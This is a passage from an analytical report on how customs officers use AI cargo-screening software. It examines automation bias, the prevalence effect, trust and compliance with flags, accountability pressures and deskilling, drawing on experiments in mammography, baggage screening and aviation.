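The biggest difference was in the nine unmarked cancers. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films, including four of the unmarked ones. Excluding those cases, readers recalled 33 percent of unmarked cancers with the software and 54 percent without it.

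Differences between the two groups of readers may explain some of this gap. Alberdi and colleagues decided on the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. The group with software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. If that group was generally more reluctant to recall patients, perhaps 9 of the 25 percentage points in the table's third row are unrelated to the missing marks.

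A rough signal detection analysis of the unmarked cases, leaving out the probably invisible cancers, suggests that readers with the software were only slightly worse at telling cancers from harmless cases (d′ of about 1.1, versus 1.3 without it) but needed much stronger evidence before they recalled someone (a criterion of 1.0, versus 0.5). These values pool all the readers and depend on only five cancers. They also don't rule out a shorter search, because a reader who looks at less of the film will find fewer cancers and fewer harmless shadows that look suspicious.

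Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe three ways a missing mark can lead to a miss. In customs, an officer might stop searching the wardrobes early because nothing is marked. She might notice an odd texture behind the cartons but decide it must be chipboard, because the software would have flagged cigarettes. Or she might be less cautious on her first look, letting a doubtful texture pass because she expects the software to catch anything serious.

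Having officers read the image before they see the software's output would do little to help an officer who is less cautious from the start. The mammogram readers had been told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. They did not have to record a verdict first, so the study does not show whether requiring one would work.

Alberdi and colleagues also found that these effects could occur in people who distrusted the software. An officer who complains about false alarms may still be reassured by an image the software did not flag.

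Some readers in the study also failed to notice that the software was missing more cancers. The first group had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30 percent of cancers. In the new set it missed 67 percent. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire about the differences, four thought the share of missed cancers was unchanged, and five found the marks more useful than before. These were professionals comparing two sets of test cases, and a customs officer releasing trucks all day has even less information about what the software misses.

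### Why people miss rare targets

Even without software, an officer would probably miss a larger share of contraband at a border crossing than in a test. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed a share of targets four times as large when targets appeared in 1 percent of images as when they appeared in 50 percent. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of images or fewer.

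The effect also occurs in professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how clinicians read the same cancers in an obvious experiment, where half the cases had cancer, and in what they thought was their ordinary work, where 1 percent did. The clinicians missed cancers at the lower prevalence that they found at the higher one. The settings also differed in other ways, but if anything the clinicians should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that American airport screeners are susceptible too.

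When targets become rare, people seem to become less willing to report them, so their hit rate and false alarm rate both fall. They also seem to look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review. The reluctance to report can be sensible, since under Bayes' rule an officer needs more evidence when contraband is rarer. Looking at fewer objects is harder to defend if the officer has time to look at the rest.

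Software adds to the problem by sorting the images, because illicit cargo is rarer among the trucks it doesn't flag. At the hypothetical crossing, about 1 in 330 flagged trucks and about 1 in 3,000 unflagged trucks carry illicit cargo. It is unclear whether that difference affects how people search, because the experiments described here tested prevalence only down to about 1 percent. Prevalence is lower than that even among flagged trucks, so the prevalence effect may weaken the search of every image, flagged or not.

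Prevalence cannot explain the mammography result, because both groups read the same cases and so had the same share of cancers. A customs administration could use a similar comparison to separate the effect of prevalence from that of the software. If officers miss more unflagged contraband with the software than without it, at the same prevalence, the software has changed how they search or decide. If they miss as much either way, replacing the software or changing its display is unlikely to help.

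Prevalence also affects how far laboratory results apply to daily work. A quarter of the ACXIS images contained illicit goods, so participants' hit rates were probably higher than they would be there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport checks well below 1 percent.

Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of images with frequent targets, in which people learned whether they were right, improved the detection of rare targets. These bursts also raised the false alarm rate, which would be expensive in customs. In a 2023 experiment reported in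 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but prevalence still had the stronger influence.

Many airports use threat image projection, which makes targets more common. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the technique also gives screeners feedback, which they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare.

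### Threats the software cannot detect

The absence of a flag lowers the odds of a threat only if the software can detect that threat. A cigarette detector that flags nothing might cut the odds of cigarettes to a third of what they were. But if only a weapons detector was run, the absence of a flag gives an officer no reason to suspect cigarettes less, because the software did not check for them.

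This could easily happen if the screen shows only whether there is a flag. In the Chinese design described earlier, some recognition programs run only when they fit the declaration, so a missing flag means different things for different loads. The screen could instead list what the software checked for and what it did not, such as "weapons: none found; cigarettes: not checked". The officer would then know which items she had to look for without the software's help.

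Some threats are not visible in any single image. *What Beirut's Port Scanners Miss About Militant Supply Chains* (Chebaklo, 2026) gives an example from the Port of Beirut, where Chebaklo sits on the port authority's board. The port's new scanners use image-analysis software that looks for unusual densities, shapes and hidden compartments, and compares each image with the shipping manifest. The system handles 60 to 100 containers an hour, compared with about 40 a day under the old arrangement with manual inspection.

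Chebaklo says the scanners correctly identified lithium batteries in one container, drone propellers in another a few days later, and fibre-optic cable in others. The goods arrived on different ships for different companies. They were legal and matched their papers, and the system cleared them. Chebaklo became concerned after news reports that militias in Lebanon were importing parts and assembling attack drones. He went through the port's documents by hand and counted the cable month by month. He also cites an investigation by the broadcaster Al Hurra that found Lebanese imports in the category for optical fibre and cable rose from 83,000 tons in 2023 to 146,000 tons in 2024.

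The images showed exactly what the importers had declared, so searching them more carefully would have changed nothing. The combination of shipments was suspicious, but nobody had asked the software or the analysts to examine it. Chebaklo wants ports to share data with security agencies and to tell the software's developers which parts militias are trying to buy.

This is one board member's account, and it does not trace any particular shipment to a militia. The import figures are also weak evidence, because drones can explain very little of the increase. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable for guidance, but even at a generous 10 kilograms of cable per drone, the extra 63,000 tons would be enough for about six million of them. A program that flagged every surge in cable imports would therefore mostly flag ordinary cable, much as an anomaly detector mostly flags harmless cargo. The example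 still shows that a container can be scanned and declared correctly and yet be part of something customs would want to stop.

### Low places in a ranked queue

Software that ranks images, like the Lithuanian system, has no sharp line between flagged and unflagged cargo. A low rank reassures the officer much as the absence of a flag does, and it reassures her more as she works down the list. The alarm thresholds calculated earlier for software with a d′ of 1.35 show how contraband would be spread over a queue of 100,000 trucks, 100 of them carrying illicit cargo.

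| Place in the queue | Illicit loads | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 38 | 1 in 130 |
| Next 20% | 37 | 1 in 540 |
| Next 25% | 16 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Bottom half | 9 | 1 in 5,600 |

An officer who starts at the top of the list will make most of her finds early. As in the example of the 60 wagons, she then runs short of time at the end of the list, where targets are rarest and the ranks are most reassuring.

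The order in which people see images may also affect how much they question the software. Iuzzolino and colleagues had people review images that a simulated program had labelled. Those who saw only high-confidence labels changed fewer of them and trusted the program more, both during the review and afterwards. The researchers also suggest that switching from high-confidence to low-confidence labels, or the reverse, may anchor people's trust. The experiment did not use X-rays, and people may have changed fewer high-confidence labels because those images were easier. But the software is almost always right during a long stretch of low-risk cargo, which could make an officer more inclined to agree with it.

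If some low-ranked images were mixed into the start of the queue with their scores hidden, officers would read at least those images without knowing that the software had ranked them low. A few high-risk trucks would wait longer as a result.

### Whether looking less closely is rational

Reading every image equally carefully wastes time if some loads are far less likely to be illicit. Alberdi and colleagues call it "normative reliance" when people correctly learn that a target is usually absent when there is no mark, and so search less. They cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that people who know an aid is imperfect may still depend on it to save effort for other tasks. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe likewise think that the way people respond to rare targets is probably adaptive in most natural circumstances.

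A simple model shows how much less time an unflagged image should get. Assume that an officer has an average of 60 seconds per image, that a quarter of images have a flag, and that the chance of spotting hidden goods within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/40). This means 63 percent after 40 seconds and 86 percent after 80, so each extra second adds less than the one before. The officer should spend each second on whichever image offers the best chance of a find. The best division of time is then the one where another second would be equally useful on a flagged or an unflagged image. Since flagged trucks are nine times as likely to be illicit, this gives them

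40 · ln 9 ≈ 88 seconds

more than unflagged ones. The second row of the table uses this division. The last two columns give the number of illicit loads found out of 100, first with software that flags 75 of them and then with software that flags only a third, as in the mammography test.

| Seconds per unflagged image | Seconds per flagged image | Found if software flags 75 of 100 | Found if software flags a third |
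|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| 38 | 126 | 87 | 73 |
| 20 | 180 | 84 | 59 |
| 0 | 240 | 75 | 33 |

With the better software, officers should clearly spend less time on unflagged images, because they then find 87 illicit loads instead of 78 in the same total time. But an unflagged load, though nine times less likely to be illicit, should still get 38 seconds, almost two-thirds of the average. Skipping unflagged images altogether gives a slightly worse result than ignoring the flags.

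The last column shows that if the software gets worse and officers keep dividing their time as before, they find fewer loads than if they treated all images alike. The loss grows with the time they have taken from unflagged images. The software could get worse if smugglers changed their methods or if it had to process a type of cargo missing from its training data.

Officers might be slow to notice. At a crossing with 500 trucks a day, where 1 in 10,000 carries contraband, they would go from finding contraband in about one flagged truck a month to one every two months. They could mistake this for bad luck for a long time, unless customs also opened some unflagged cargo at random. The model also makes reduced attention look safer than it is, because it treats all contraband as equally harmful and equally detectable by the software.

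## How officers come to trust or discount the software

Officers form their opinions of the software from what trainers and colleagues tell them, from the results they happen to see, and from comparing it with their own ability to read a scan. The experiments on how people form such opinions tested students and airport screeners with simulated software, so they are only indirect evidence about customs officers.

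### Reputation and self-confidence

People differ in how inclined they are to trust a machine before they have used it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured this inclination in 75 adults, who then did a picture-memory task with advice from a simulated aid. Both the inclination and the aid's reliability predicted how much participants trusted the aid at the end.

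Describing an aid favourably doesn't necessarily make people rely on it more. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which participants were told either that the aid made about 80 percent of its decisions correctly or that the same aid failed 20 percent of the time. Those who heard the positive version accepted its "no target" verdicts less often, but the two groups followed its alarms equally often.

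According to a common theory, people use an aid when they trust it more than themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this on 80 students who sorted intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid that was better at the task than they were, and half had one that was worse. The students trusted the better aid only about as much as themselves, when they should have trusted it more. They trusted the worse aid less than themselves but still partly followed it, contrary to the theory. Self-confidence was not measurably related to how far students followed the advice, and trust was modestly related only to accepting the aid's all-clear.

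### What officers can learn from search results

Officers find out whether a truck was illicit if they search it, but almost never if they release it, and this distorts what they learn about the software. In the earlier example, 1 truck in 1,000 at the crossing is illicit and the officer gives every flag the right weight. Out of 100,000 trucks, she would see roughly these results.

| | Trucks | Detained | Finds | Finds per 1,000 detained |
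|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25,050 | 8,060 | 64 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 74,950 | 1,960 | 8 | 4 |

Flagged trucks are nine times as likely to carry contraband as unflagged ones, but among the trucks an officer searches, she finds it only twice as often in the flagged ones. She detains an unflagged truck only when she sees something quite suspicious in the image, so the unflagged trucks she searches are more likely to carry contraband than unflagged trucks in general. An officer who compared the two find rates would conclude that flags are much less useful than they are.

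She also releases 28 illicit loads. The software had flagged 11 of them, but she will probably never learn that those flags were right. To her they look like 11 more false alarms that she correctly dismissed, which may strengthen her confidence in her own reading. Her distrust can sustain itself, because if she no longer detains trucks when the software flags them, she won't make the finds that could change her mind.

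### When an error should count for more than a success

People usually lose trust faster than they gain it. Yang and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurising plant. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply both times it failed.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from an aid, and chose again. They learned whether their final answer was right and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time.

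| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust two to four times as much as good advice raised it. Trust fell most when people gave up a correct answer because of bad advice, and less when they ignored the advice and came to no harm. Yang and colleagues treat the difference between these two cases as a bias, because the advice was equally bad in both.

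Errors may reasonably affect trust more than correct answers do. Suppose a participant is unsure whether her aid is right 90 percent of the time or 70 percent. An error is three times as likely from the worse aid, while a correct answer is about 1.3 times as likely from the better one. It would therefore take more than four correct answers to offset one error.

When contraband is rare, a find is much stronger evidence about whether the software works than a fruitless search is. Suppose customs searches every flagged truck, and an officer wonders whether the software has the ACXIS error rates or is flagging a quarter of all trucks at random. Working software would lead to a find about once in 330 searches, and random flags once in 1,000, so a find is three times as likely if the software works. A fruitless search is almost equally likely either way, so it would take about 550 of them to cancel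 out the evidence from one find.

An officer who lost four points of trust after each fruitless search, as Yang's participants did after bad advice, would badly misjudge the software. At that rate, 25 fruitless searches would take her trust from 100 to 0, though in practice it would probably level off sooner, since the same group found in earlier work that trust stabilises with repeated use. Even when the software works as intended, 200 fruitless searches in a row are more likely than not, and they should barely change her opinion of it.

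Some errors also reduce trust more than others. Chavaillaz and colleagues cite experiments by Madhavan in which people who saw an aid miss easy targets then preferred their own judgement, even in complex situations where the aid was right. Judging cargo software by its easy mistakes could mislead officers, because it may confuse a steel bracket with a weapon and still recognise cigarettes that most officers would overlook.

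### Why trust ratings and behaviour diverge

Officers' answers to a questionnaire about trust may not show how they use the software. In a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, students worked with an aid that was right either 72 or 91 percent of the time. Those with the more accurate aid followed 82 percent of its flags, compared with 67 percent for the others, and also accepted its all-clear more often. But both groups gave the aid similar trust ratings, averaging about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

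Participants noticed that one aid was more reliable than the other, but they underestimated both. On average, they rated the 72 percent aid as about 62 percent reliable and the 91 percent aid as about 71 percent reliable.

The kind of false alarm also changed behaviour without changing trust. According to the detailed results, students followed 79 percent of flags when the wrongly marked objects resembled weapons and 70 percent when they did not, and they detected targets better in the second case. (The abstract, which an earlier section discussed, has this the wrong way round.)

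Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar gap between how much people trusted an aid and how much they followed it. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right made them follow the aid more, but it did not raise their trust ratings.

One possible reason is that people rate an aid against their expectations, so a mediocre aid and a good one can get the same rating. Behaviour also depends on things a trust question doesn't measure, such as how clearly the person can see the object and how much effort a second look would take. An administration that wants to know whether officers use flags well should therefore look at their decisions. Those decisions are also easy to misread, as a comparison of experts and novices shows.

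### Do experienced screeners defer more?

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared how certified screeners and students searched greyscale images for guns and knives. Half of each group had a simulated aid that was right 75 percent of the time. The aid flagged every image that contained a weapon, but it sometimes flagged a harmless bag or marked the wrong object.

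The aid raised the students' d′ from 1.15 to 1.49. The screeners' d′ barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.33, perhaps because they already found guns and knives easy to detect. The two groups gave the aid similar trust ratings, but the screeners agreed with it more often. The study suggests that experience had made the screeners better judges of the aid's reliability, and that they used it to confirm decisions they had already reached.

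A simpler explanation is that the study counted any rejection of a flagged bag as compliance, and most flagged bags did contain a weapon. A skilled screener who ignored the aid would still have rejected many of them. The scores of people who worked without the aid can be used to estimate how often each group would have agreed with it just by judging the bags correctly, assuming that false alarms and wrongly placed marks were equally common.

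| | Agreement with flags, expected from own reading | Agreement with flags, actual | Agreement with no flag, expected from own reading | Agreement with no flag, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 62% | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Students | 41% | 58% | 89% | 88% |

Skill alone would have produced a gap of about 21 points in compliance, and the actual gap was 18, so the result is not evidence that experts defer more to software or are better at judging its reliability. The analysis of compliance also covered only 12 screeners, because three of the 15 with the aid kept it switched off throughout.

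Agreement rates in customs logs would be just as hard to interpret. Wiczorek and Meyer used a better measure, which compares a person's threshold for saying yes with and without the aid. Customs could make the same comparison by having officers read some images with the software's output hidden.

### Three levels of reliability at the airport

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports the most useful experiment on discounted flags. It tested 122 professional screeners with simulated software that drew red frames around possible explosives. (Later studies spell Hügli as Huegli.) CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) describes the three versions of the software. The first resembled equipment then in use at airports. The second had a stricter alarm threshold but was equally good at telling explosives from harmless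 objects. The third imitated a policy of switching the software on for only a quarter of bags.

| Simulated software | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Flags that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like existing equipment | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners detected complete bombs well with all three versions of the software, at joint hit rates of 79 to 88 percent. They were confident about these and gained little from the software. Bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like any organic mass, were harder to detect. The first two versions helped much more with these than the third, but screeners still did worse than the software would have done alone. With the first version, they dismissed about half of the correct flags on bare explosives, which puts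 their joint hit rate between 43 and 57 percent, compared with 86 percent for the software alone.

The screeners were good at dismissing false flags. The first version of the software produced four times as many false alarms as the others, but the screeners and software together had about the same false alarm rate with all three. This skill would be even more useful in customs, where dismissing a false flag can save officers from unloading a container.

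The experiment also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of such software. The published rates imply that around 9 percent of the bags contained explosives. At that prevalence, the third version was right about 88 percent of the time and the first about 81 percent. An officer who heard only those figures would wrongly trust the third version more, although the first found four times as many explosives.

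### Crying wolf or responding to low precision

Hügli and colleagues call the dismissal of correct flags a strong *cry-wolf effect*, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many have been false. Under Bayes' rule, an officer should respond less to flags when fewer of them are right, so the effect is harmful only if officers discount flags more than the rule justifies.

The screeners' overall compliance followed precision closely. They followed about 30 percent of flags when 30 percent were right, and about half when half were right. Compliance was nearly the same for the first and third versions, which had the same precision but very different false alarm rates. This suggests that the share of wrong flags mattered more than their number.

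Screeners who follow flags at the same rate as the flags are correct may be judging them well or badly. If 30 percent of flags are correct, a screener who could tell every correct flag from every false one would follow 30 percent of them, but so would a screener who picked 30 percent at random. These screeners were in between, since they followed correct flags more often than false ones but still let through half of the flagged bare explosives.

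That is far too many for a bomb, because a flag with a precision of 30 percent means a nearly one-in-three chance of an explosive before the screener looks at the image. The screeners demanded too much proof for so serious a threat, as in the later experiment with bombs in electronic devices. Earlier false alarms may or may not have caused this.

Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions when precision is below 50 percent, and CASRA specifies that operators should send every flagged bag for a further search. The 50 percent cut-off does not suit customs, where precision may be below 1 percent for every kind of flag. The cost rule described earlier would be a better basis, since it sets a lower cut-off for weapons than for cigarettes.

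An administration could test whether customs officers suffer from a cry-wolf effect by comparing their decisions on similar flagged images after a run of fruitless searches and after a recent find. If neither the software nor the traffic has changed, the recent search results should have almost no bearing on those decisions.

### How far people fall short of good teamwork

Officers can fail to get the full benefit of flags even when they don't dismiss them. In the 2017 experiment by Bartlett and McCarley, people doing an abstract yes-or-no task with a 93 percent reliable aid did worse than if they had ideally combined its judgement with their own.

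Each statistical model in such a comparison describes a different way to combine two judgments. The table shows results from six of them for a person who is right 77 percent of the time alone (a d′ of 1.5) and an aid that is right 93 percent of the time. The calculations assume that half the images contain a target and that the person and the aid make independent errors.

| How the person uses the aid | Errors per 1,000 images |
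|---|---|
| Weighs both sets of evidence by how good each source is | 49 |
| Gives both sets of evidence equal weight | 58 |
| Requires less evidence after the aid's yes and more after its no | 65 |
| Leaves every decision to the aid, as the better of the two | 70 |
| Follows the aid on 93 percent of images, herself on the rest | 81 |
| Follows the aid on half of the images, herself on the rest | 148 |
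| Ignores the aid | 227 |

The first two methods need a graded score from the aid. The third needs only a plain flag, and is the method the customs officer was assumed to use in the earlier calculations.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) repeated the test with colour X-ray images of bags that might contain a knife. The aid was again right 93 percent of the time, but the results were worse than in the abstract task. Performance was closest to the least efficient model in the comparison, in which the person follows the aid at random half the time. Participants may not have used this strategy, because other bad strategies can produce the same score.

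The three experiments varied when the aid's output appeared relative to the image, how certain people were about what the target looked like, and how common targets were. The results were similar each time, so showing officers the flag later may not be enough to make them use it well.

A customs administration that upgrades its software may get only part of the benefit. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with a reliability of 85 or 96 percent improved people's performance, while one with 60 percent did not. But *Leaving money on the table*, which tested 127 participants in 2023, found that people fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest. People evidently do not increase their dependence enough when an aid improves or when they need it more.

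If the officer at the hypothetical crossing followed the software on half the images, she would catch 68 percent of contraband and detain 18 percent of harmless trucks. If she used the flags well, she would catch 72 percent and detain 9.9 percent.

### Over-reliance or under-use

Wiczorek and Meyer write that most studies find that people use automation too little. The cockpit and mammography experiments in the previous section point to the opposite danger, that people depend on a computer to notice things for them. These findings conflict less than they seem because the experiments tested different situations.

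In the experiments that show under-use, people usually look at one image at a time, have no other task, and can accept or reject the aid's answer. The aid is often more accurate than they are. Over-reliance appeared in the cockpit when people were busy and the computer failed to alert them to something, and in mammography when software that had missed two-thirds of the cancers left an image unmarked.

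How good the aid is compared with the person also matters. Wiczorek and Meyer produced both failures in the same task. The figures are values of d′.

| | Students alone | Aid alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse aid | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Students with the better aid relied on it too little. Feedback after every decision brought their performance close to the aid's own, but not above it. Students with the worse aid would have done better without it, and feedback did not help them.

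The students in the second group relied on the aid too much, but some reliance was still better than none, since even a weak aid provides some information. If the aid's errors were independent of their own, students who adjusted their thresholds correctly could have raised their d′ to about 2.0. Wiczorek and Meyer therefore go too far in concluding that this group should have ignored the aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that both groups were trying to act like members of a team. People may feel that they should make some use of even a poor assistant, and contribute something themselves even when the assistant is very good. This would explain why people seem to rely partly on the assistant and partly on themselves regardless of which is better, but the experiment did not test it.

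False alarms may also lead officers to doubt the software's flags, while misses may lead them to doubt that an unflagged image is clear. Earlier research had found that false alarms harmed performance more than misses, but a baggage experiment in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time, found no evidence of this.

Customs officers could develop both failures at once, ignoring the software's flags while still taking the absence of a flag as a sign of safety, because nearly every flag they check is false and nearly every unflagged truck is harmless. Suppose an officer detains only half of the illicit loads that the software flags, as the screeners did with bare explosives, and reads unflagged images as in the earlier example. She would catch about 46 of every 100 illicit loads, compared with 61 without the software.

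Whether officers miss more illicit loads by dismissing correct flags or by relying on the absence of a flag depends on how many the software finds. When it flags 75 of every 100 illicit loads, most of the possible losses come from dismissing correct flags. An officer who used those flags well but released every unflagged truck would miss only eight or nine loads that she would otherwise have found. If the software flagged only a third, as in the mammography test, finding the other 67 would depend entirely on her own search, and relying on the absence of a flag would do more damage.

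## Responsibility and time pressure in a shared decision

Once software has assessed an image, the officer's decision is also a decision to agree or disagree with the software's output. According to the WTO, Lithuania's DIRVA stores users' actions alongside that output so that others can review the decision later. If cocaine turns up inland, a supervisor can check the log to see whether the officer had a warning. The cost rule described earlier counts the harm a mistake does to the public, but not the consequences for the officer.

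### What each choice can cost the officer

No published study seems to have measured how customs managers treat officers who follow or override flags, so the entries in the table are inferred from the officer's position.

| Software | Officer | If the load is illicit | If the load is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Detains | A find, with the credit shared | A needless search that she can easily defend |
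| Flag | Releases | Usually nobody finds out, but if they do, the log shows a dismissed warning | Nobody notices that she was right |
| No flag | Releases | Usually nobody finds out, and if they do, the software missed it too | Nobody notices |
| No flag | Detains | A find that is all her own | A needless search that was her idea |

An officer who correctly dismisses a flag saves a trader money and a search team up to two hours, but the truck leaves like any other and she gets no credit. If she is wrong, she is held responsible for the worst outcome in the table. Detaining an unflagged truck can bring her credit, but rarely does. In the earlier example, she would search about 245 unflagged trucks for each find.

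The following numbers are invented to illustrate how far this could distort her decisions. Suppose she thinks only of trouble for herself. A needless search brings her 1 point of trouble if the software flagged the truck and 4 points if it didn't. One missed load in 50 is discovered, which brings her 100,000 points if she had dismissed a flag and 10,000 if there was no flag. A miss therefore brings her 2,000 points on average with a flag and 200 without. She will detain a flagged truck when the odds of contraband are better than 1 to 2,000, but an unflagged one only when they are better than 1 to 50. Under the cost rule, with the costs assumed earlier, she would detain either truck when the odds are better than 1 to 500.

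Suppose a supervisor responds to complaints about queues by deducting 40 points from the officer for every needless search, whether or not the truck was flagged. She now searches a flagged truck if the odds that it is illicit are better than 1 to 50, and an unflagged truck if they are better than 1 to 5. The table shows the results at the crossing where 100 of every 100,000 trucks are illicit and the software flags 75 of those 100.

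| | Flagged illicit loads found | Unflagged illicit loads found | Needless searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer follows the cost rule | 64 | 8 | 9,900 |
| Officer fears dismissing a flag | 73 | Fewer than 1 | 16,800 |
| Officer fears every needless search | 23 | 0 | 550 |

The second row shows defensive detention, in which the officer sends two-thirds of harmless flagged trucks to search, instead of one-third, and almost never acts on a suspicion of her own. Total finds rise slightly, from 72 to about 74, so a manager who looked only at seizures would see an improvement, but the officer now adds nothing to the software, which would have caught 75 by itself. The third row shows routine release, in which she releases most of the trucks that the software correctly flagged.

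Real officers presumably also want to catch smugglers, so their behaviour should be less extreme. The direction of the pressure on them probably changes with events. On an ordinary day, people complain about delays while missed contraband stays hidden, so the pressure favours releasing cargo. After a well-publicised miss, officers are safest detaining whatever the software flags.

Neither distortion would arise if the officer's penalty for a miss were the same with or without a flag, her penalty for a needless search were too, and the two penalties were in proportion to the harm each error does to the public. Managers could come closer to that by asking whether her decision was reasonable given everything on the screen, with the flag as one piece of evidence.

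### Whether accountability makes people check

Researchers have tested whether people rely less blindly on a computer when they expect to answer for their decisions. The best-known study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), used a flight simulation and held some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias, with participants missing fewer events and following fewer wrong recommendations.

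*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable. This suggests that accountability helps officers most when the software is poor.

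Professional pilots did not respond the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomized one, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. If so, customs officers are more likely to resemble the pilots than the students.

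Just telling people that they are responsible also seems to do little. Kupfer and colleagues had people choose job applicants from a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some participants read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest received general information. Only the warning about errors made people check more. This doesn't contradict the flight experiment, because reading a sentence about responsibility is a much weaker experience than expecting an interview. But it suggests that a line on the officer's screen saying "you are responsible for this decision" would be nearly useless.

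Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, noted that earlier experiments were short and had the researcher in the room as an authority figure. Wilkins tested 40 people in a computer game played with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The evidence is thin because the study used eleven measures with only 40 people. It is also unknown how long such effects last, which matters because an officer may read scans for years.

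The most important difference between these experiments and customs work may be what people are held accountable for. Participants in the flight simulation were accountable for accuracy whether or not they agreed with the computer. A customs administration that required explanations only for overrides would hold officers accountable for disagreeing with the AI, and the easiest way for them to avoid explaining would be to agree.

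### Feeling less responsible

An officer may also work differently because she feels that the decision is no longer fully hers. Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a decision aid can become a "moral buffer" between people and the results of their actions. She writes mainly about military systems, but the idea applies easily to cargo screening. An officer who detains a family's household goods because the software flagged them can feel that the software made the decision.

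Psychologists study a related feeling, the *sense of agency*, which is the experience of causing an outcome by one's own action. Research cited by Le et al. (2026) found that people often have less of it when they share control with a machine, as in automated driving or remote operation. Le et al.'s own experiments used two standard measures to compare people working alone with people working alongside a virtual partner called Bobby. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports that participants rated their control lower with Bobby present. But they also perceived less time between their action and its result, which researchers usually interpret as a stronger unconscious sense of agency.

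Explanations may help people keep a conscious feeling of control when they work with AI. In a simulated driving experiment, *Aligning Minds and Machines*, people felt less in control when AI assisted them than when they drove by themselves, and explanations of the AI's choices restored part of that feeling.

None of these studies tested people who read X-rays. A stronger feeling of control also may not lead to better decisions, since an officer could feel fully in charge and still overlook smuggled cigarettes. An administration would have to measure both. It could ask officers after a sample of decisions how far the decision was their own, and check whether those who say "hardly at all" also find less of the contraband that the software misses.

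### Whether officers lose their skill

Officers learn to read X-ray images of cargo through practice. If software takes over much of the search, they may get worse at the part left to them. No study has followed customs officers for long enough to find out, and the nearest evidence comes from medicine.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks growths in the bowel, but doctors there still did some examinations without it. In these unaided examinations, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28 percent before the software arrived to about 22 percent afterwards. Any decline in skill would have been surprisingly quick, but the study compared two periods of a few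 months without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

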